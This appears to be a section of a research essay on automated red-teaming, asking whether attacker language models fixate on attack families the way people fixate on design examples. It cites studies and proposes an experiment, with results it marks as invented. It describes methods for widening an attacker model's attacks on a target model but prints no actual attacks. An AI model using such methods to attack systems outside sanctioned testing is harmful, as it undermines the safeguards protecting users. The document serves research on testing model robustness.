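| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first attacks of separate sessions fall into a few families | Narrow starting distribution | Count the families in many first attacks with no history | Assign a different family to each session |
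| Attacks narrow over training, although each starts from an empty context | Reward for success | Compare the attacker before and after training on the same prompts | Reward new techniques, or train on each family separately |
| Attacks narrow during a session and widen after a reset | Imitation of earlier attacks, or misleading feedback | Remove the attacks and the feedback separately | Use a short log of families and limit attempts on each |
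| Attacks stay narrow after a reset but widen when retrieval is off | A narrow attack library | Run matched sessions with and without retrieval | Switch retrieval off for some sessions |
| The diversity score rises but the number of families doesn't | Reward for different wording | Label the successful attacks by technique | Reward technique instead of text distance |
| One family never succeeds | A resistant target, or too few attempts | Count the attempts made with that family | Spend more attempts on it before ruling it out |

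## Is this the same thing as human fixation, and what experiment would show it?

People and models can copy an example in similar ways for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may not help the other. Comparing them also shows what an experiment on red-team attackers would need to control for.

### How people and models compare

Psychologists can't delete an example from a person's memory. They can only wait for it to fade, and participants in the creature-drawing experiments were still copying features after 23 minutes. Researchers can remove an attacker's earlier attacks completely by deleting them from its context, as long as no archive puts them back.

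*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) measured how deleting the history affects a model that is stuck. Models revised short texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count, while a program listed every remaining error. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. The researchers took 203 runs in which one of two small models had started repeating itself and continued each run twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its error report. Without the history, the next draft escaped the repetition more often, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B.

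So a model's own earlier text can keep it stuck on one approach, much as an example can with a person. But in nine other combinations of model and task, deleting the history changed the escape rate by between −61 and +36 points. In some of them, the history had helped the model avoid repeats. Escaping also did little to improve the final result. After the deletion, only 22% of the Llama runs and 8% of the GLM runs met every requirement, 11 and 5 points more than with the history. A red-team attacker might likewise leave an attack family and still fail to break the target.

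People sometimes borrow from an example unconsciously. In a model's context, only the labels around an attack indicate who wrote it, so if a researcher pasted an old attack into the model's side of the conversation, the model would compute the same probabilities as if it had just written the attack.

Whether a model wrote the earlier replies itself may still matter in practice. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did better when their own earlier replies were removed, but did better with the replies left in when those came from the original recorded conversations. The recorded replies may have been more useful, though. Unconscious borrowing is probably most like a preference for one family of attacks that the attacker learned in training, because nothing in the context shows which rewarded attacks produced that preference.

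Models also often respond better than people to a request for different ideas. Deng and colleagues liken people's difficulty to the white bear effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They suggest that language models are immune to this effect, but two studies of models told to avoid a concept cast doubt on that.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. Even when the model obeyed an instruction not to mention a concept, the classifiers detected that concept more strongly than one the prompt never mentioned. This is unsurprising, since the prompt had named the forbidden concept, but the concept also influenced the content of the obedient responses. For example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning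 knives might write about chopping.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that a forbidden concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when long or related text followed. A list of attack families to avoid could cause the same rebound if a long session follows it. Asking for something different doesn't always work either. Akke and colleagues found that their instruction to explore changed nothing.

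### Is a fresh session a new person?

Resetting a model removes an example more thoroughly than a break does for a person, because the model carries no memory from one session to the next. But a reset may not free the model from fixation. Every fresh session uses the same weights, so ten sessions are more like one person starting ten times than like ten people.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much variation a fresh start adds, though in survey answers rather than attacks. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and asked 15 attitude questions. Repeated runs of a model on the same profile varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people who shared a profile.

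Changing the profile had a much larger effect. Relative to the total variance of the human answers, the variance due to the profile was 62% with Gemini, 47% with GPT-5-mini and 19% with the people themselves. If attackers behave similarly, changing the instructions should add far more variety than restarting with the same ones. This fits the gains from ordinary personas in the fitness-product experiment.

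Comparing a reset model to a single person is too generous to the model in one respect. A person who starts again can remember what they tried last time and choose something else, whereas a reset model is as likely to begin with its most common idea as it was the first time.

Models do eventually produce rare ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but 36 other comparisons also appeared. Of these 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in the 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Much of the variety therefore came from models listing several ideas in the same context, and relatively little came from starting new contexts. Five of the models wrote most of these lists, so their habits may explain part of the pattern.

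Switching to another model may not help much. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that different models also tend to give similar creative answers. The amount of overlap is uncertain, though. Schaeffer and colleagues examined an earlier study that took a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded that threshold. The earlier study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the overlap is probably real.

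### Is "fixation" the right word?

The strongest reason to use the word "fixation" for models is that psychologists identify it by behavior. They don't agree on its mechanism in people, but they can still test for it by comparing people who saw an example with people who didn't, and researchers can run the same test on a model.

The human research also helps predict how models behave. Perttula and Liikkanen suggested that dissimilar examples prevent fixation. Consistent with this, the attacker in FLIRT repeated itself far less when three human-written examples stayed in its context.

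The strongest objection to the word "fixation" is that it can obscure what causes the narrowing. Crilly and Cardoso define design fixation as restricted exploration "due to an unconscious bias resulting from prior experiences, knowledge or assumptions". It isn't clear how to test whether a model's bias is unconscious, but Chen and colleagues kept "unconscious" when they adapted the definition for generative AI.

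If we drop "unconscious" from the definition, "prior knowledge" could include everything a model learned in training, and almost any narrow output would count as fixation. Tava's trained attackers would qualify even though they never saw an earlier attack. A developer deciding whether to clear the context needs to know whether the context caused the narrowing, but this broader definition doesn't separate narrowing caused by the context from narrowing caused by training.

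Not all remedies for human fixation work for models. Taking a break, for example, does nothing for a model because the text in its context doesn't change.

The word "fixation" is still useful for a narrower claim, that an attack in the context makes another attack from the same family more likely. This claim implies nothing about consciousness or mechanism, and an experiment can test it.

### A deciding experiment

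Counting repeats in ordinary sessions would not be enough to show fixation. In the ten-family example from the reset calculations, an attacker with no memory would use the same family for its first two attacks 26% of the time before training and 81% after (the sums of the squared family probabilities). These repeats would look like severe fixation, even though they come entirely from the attacker's preferences.

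The experimenters should choose the family of the first attack at random to separate copying from preference. They start by asking the attacker to write attacks from each of eight families, testing them on the target, and saving several successes and failures from each. Each session then opens with a saved attack from a randomly chosen family. The experimenters leave out the instruction that named the family, because the attacker might otherwise keep following it.

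The attacker then writes 20 more attacks on the same test behavior, at a temperature above zero. The attacker's and target's weights stay frozen throughout. The attacker's instructions are to produce successful attacks of as many different kinds as possible. If the instructions were only to succeed, copying a working attack would be a sensible way to follow them.

Before each new attack, the attacker sees the original instructions and one of the following:

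- **Empty context:** nothing else.
- **Own attacks:** the opening attack and everything the attacker has written since, all on its own side of the conversation.
- **Another session's attacks:** the attacks from a paired session, labeled as another tester's work.
- **Avoid list:** the names of the families used so far, with a request to avoid them.

The last three conditions each have two versions. One includes all attempts and their results, and half of its sessions open with a failed attack. The other includes only successful attacks, so every session opens with one. Repeating the family of a failed opening attack would be the closest equivalent to Jansson and Smith's participants copying an example's flaws.

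The condition with another session's attacks also tests a practical case, in which a developer clears the context but leaves an attack library in place.

The experiment needs a control for context length, like the one in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). In conversations about tasks such as math and coding, that study replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either written once or repeated to match the original length. Across 264 conversations, the two versions raised the final score by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the content of the earlier replies mattered more than their length. A red-teaming version would put neutral filler where the attacks would have been.

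Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. A few attacks might have a similarly large influence on later ones, so the experimenters should use several opening attacks from each family.

The avoid list needs its own control, which names the same families without asking the attacker to avoid them. This separates the effect of the request from the effect of mentioning the families.

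The first measurement is excess repetition:

E = (1/8) × Σ_f [P(next attack in f | opening attack in f) − P(next attack in f | empty context)]

Here f stands for a family. If every attack belongs to exactly one of the eight families, the base rates for an empty context average 12.5%, however uneven the attacker's preferences are. A positive E means the attacker imitates the opening attack, and a negative E means it avoids that attack's family. E can range from −12.5 to +87.5 percentage points, so a small negative value can reflect strong avoidance.

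The second measurement is coverage after 20 attacks. The experimenters should count the opening family as covered in every condition, including the one with an empty context, because they already have a successful attack from it. Otherwise, an attacker that reasonably stopped using that family would appear to have lost coverage. Perttula and Liikkanen identified the same problem in studies that excluded the example's categories from people's scores.

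To test the effect of reward, the experimenters run everything on an untrained attacker and on a copy already trained for success. With the two controls, there are nine conditions of 400 sessions each. This requires 144,000 attacks, less than half as many as the target runs in AutoPI's full sweep. The sampling error for each repetition rate would be at most about five percentage points either way.

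### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Fixation | Narrow starting distribution | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage from an empty context | No prediction | Low even before training | Lower after training |
| Excess repetition with attacks in view | Above zero | Zero | Zero |
| Coverage with own attacks in view, compared with an empty context | Lower | Same | Same |
| Repetition when filler replaces the attacks | Returns to the base rate | Stays at the base rate | Stays at the base rate |
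| Repetition with an avoid list, compared with own attacks | Lower | No prediction | No prediction |

The zero for reward assumes that training didn't teach the attacker to copy, although it did in an early pilot by Padmakumar and colleagues. The explanations can also be true together, as in these invented results, where "Repeats" is the share of sessions in which the next attack came from the opening family.

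| Context | Untrained: repeats | Untrained: coverage | Trained: repeats | Trained: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12% | 60% | 13% | 35% |
| Neutral filler | 13% | 60% | 12% | 35% |
| Own attacks, successes only | 60% | 42% | 30% | 33% |
| Own attacks, all attempts | 37% | 50% | 22% | 34% |
| Another session's attacks, successes only | 58% | 44% | 29% | 33% |
| Avoid list, successes only | 4% | 72% | 9% | 44% |

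The untrained attacker shows clear fixation. With its successes in its context, it repeats the opening family 48 percentage points more often than it would from an empty context. Filler doesn't have this effect, so the length of the context isn't the cause. Clearing the context raises coverage from 42% to 60%. Another session's attacks cause almost as much repetition as the attacker's own, so a library of old successes would undo most of the benefit of clearing.

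The results for all attempts show that this attacker copies successes and largely ignores failures, unlike the people who copied an example's flaws. When the opening attack succeeded, the context before the next attack is the same as in the successes-only version, so about 60% of those sessions should repeat the family. Half of the sessions opened with a failure, and the overall rate of 37% implies that only about 14% of those repeated the family, which is close to the base rate.

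The trained attacker also shows fixation, with 17 points of excess repetition, but clearing its context raises coverage only from 33% to 35%. The untrained attacker reaches 60% from the same empty context. Training therefore accounts for 25 points of the 27-point gap, and the context for two. A developer who looked only at repetition would expect a reset to help much more than it does.

The untrained attacker also has a somewhat narrow starting distribution. If its attacks succeed 40% of the time in every family, spreading them evenly across families would give about 69% coverage, compared with the 60% it reaches from an empty context.

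The avoid list does better than a reset for both attackers. For the untrained attacker, it also does better than an even spread, because the attacker makes fewer attempts on families it has already covered. In this example, the developer should replace the old attacks with a list of successful families instead of leaving the context empty.

Real results could show the opposite. If the attacker repeated the opening family less than 12% of the time with its own attacks in view, and its coverage rose above 60%, it would be using those attacks as a record of what it had tried. Clearing the context would then reduce coverage. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, deleting history helped with some models and tasks and hurt with others, so a result from one attacker and one target shouldn't settle the question for other pairs.
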